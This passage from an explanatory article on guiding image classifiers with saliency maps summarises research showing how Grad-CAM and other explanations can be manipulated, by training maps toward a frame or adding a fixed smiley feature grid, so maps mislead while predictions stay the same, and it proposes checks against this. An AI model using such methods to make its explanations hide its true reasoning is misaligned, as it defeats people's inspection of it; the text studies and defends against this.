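where $h$ is the saliency map, $d$ its number of cells and $m$ a mask of their choice. If $m$ were the annotator's box, this would be ordinary guidance, much like the $L_1$ loss. They chose a frame around the edge of the picture instead. By their own threshold, Grad-CAM maps moved to the frame in 82 to 97 per cent of 10,000 test photographs, depending on the network, while accuracy fell by only 0.7 to 1.9 points.

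They then tested whether a network that they had trained to hide its most salient pixels had come to rely on different parts of the picture. When they removed regions of each photograph in the order given by the original network's map, the predictions of the original and manipulated networks deteriorated almost identically. When they followed the manipulated network's map instead, the predictions deteriorated more slowly than when they removed regions at random. The manipulated network still relied on much the same regions as before, but its map now highlighted less important ones.

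Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, changed a network's Grad-CAM maps without any training. Grad-CAM adds up the network's feature grids, so they added a grid containing a picture of a smiley, with very large values and a strong connection to the next layer. The smiley is always the same, so it changes the score by a constant amount, and they subtracted that constant. Grad-CAM then showed a smiley for every photograph. The network's accuracy went from 71.592 to 71.594 per cent, a difference they attribute to rounding.

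In another version, a small added network produces a different picture for each photograph, and the scores change by at most 0.01. In principle, the added network could be an object detector. Grad-CAM would then highlight the wolf in every photograph and score almost perfectly against the boxes, while the original snow classifier still determined the labels. Viering and colleagues don't consider Grad-CAM broken, since it is useful for networks that nobody has tampered with.

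Other saliency methods share this problem with Grad-CAM. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) show mathematically in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that for any classifier there is another that behaves the same on the data but has arbitrarily different saliency maps. They also propose changes that make existing saliency methods harder to manipulate.

Developers who use guidance in good faith want the predictions to change, but a better map lowers the loss whether or not they do. The Waterbirds results show that guidance can change predictions, but there is no comparable evidence for the VOC and COCO photographs.

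One easy check is to compute maps with a saliency method that was not used in training. When Heo and colleagues trained the VGG19 network to move its Grad-CAM maps to the frame, the LRP maps also moved there for only 5.8 per cent of photographs, and the gradient maps for none. SmoothGrad was also hard to manipulate, since moving its maps convincingly lowered top-5 accuracy by about 10 points. But the second method may have faults of its own, so agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than a test with new backgrounds.

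### When a box is a fair target

A box is a reasonable target when the object alone is enough to identify the class and the developers expect the surroundings to change. Both conditions hold for a leaf classifier that will be used outside the laboratory and a bird classifier that will be used in new habitats. The misleading cue also has to lie outside the box and be separable from the object. Training with boxes would not stop a classifier from relying on a copyright tag inside a horse's box, or on the view from which an X-ray was taken.

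The box is a poor target when the surroundings are sound evidence. A person may recognise a grey smudge as a cup only because it stands on a kitchen table, and a classifier trained to ignore the table would lose that clue. In the pneumonia study, ActDiff helped when the view was misleading but lowered the area under the curve from 0.76 to 0.60 when the view was uninformative. Developers who already know the shortcut can mark it instead of the object. The masks for the skin photographs covered only the coloured patch, so the network could still use the rest of the picture. Training with these masks still reduced the detection of cancers, so developers who use a narrower mask still need to check accuracy for each group.

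After training a classifier with guidance, developers should measure its accuracy separately for each combination of object and background, including the usual ones, and compare the results with those of the same network trained without guidance. They should also test it on pictures with the object removed. If a guided classifier still labels a picture "wolf" when only the snow remains, it still relies on the snow, regardless of what its saliency maps highlight.
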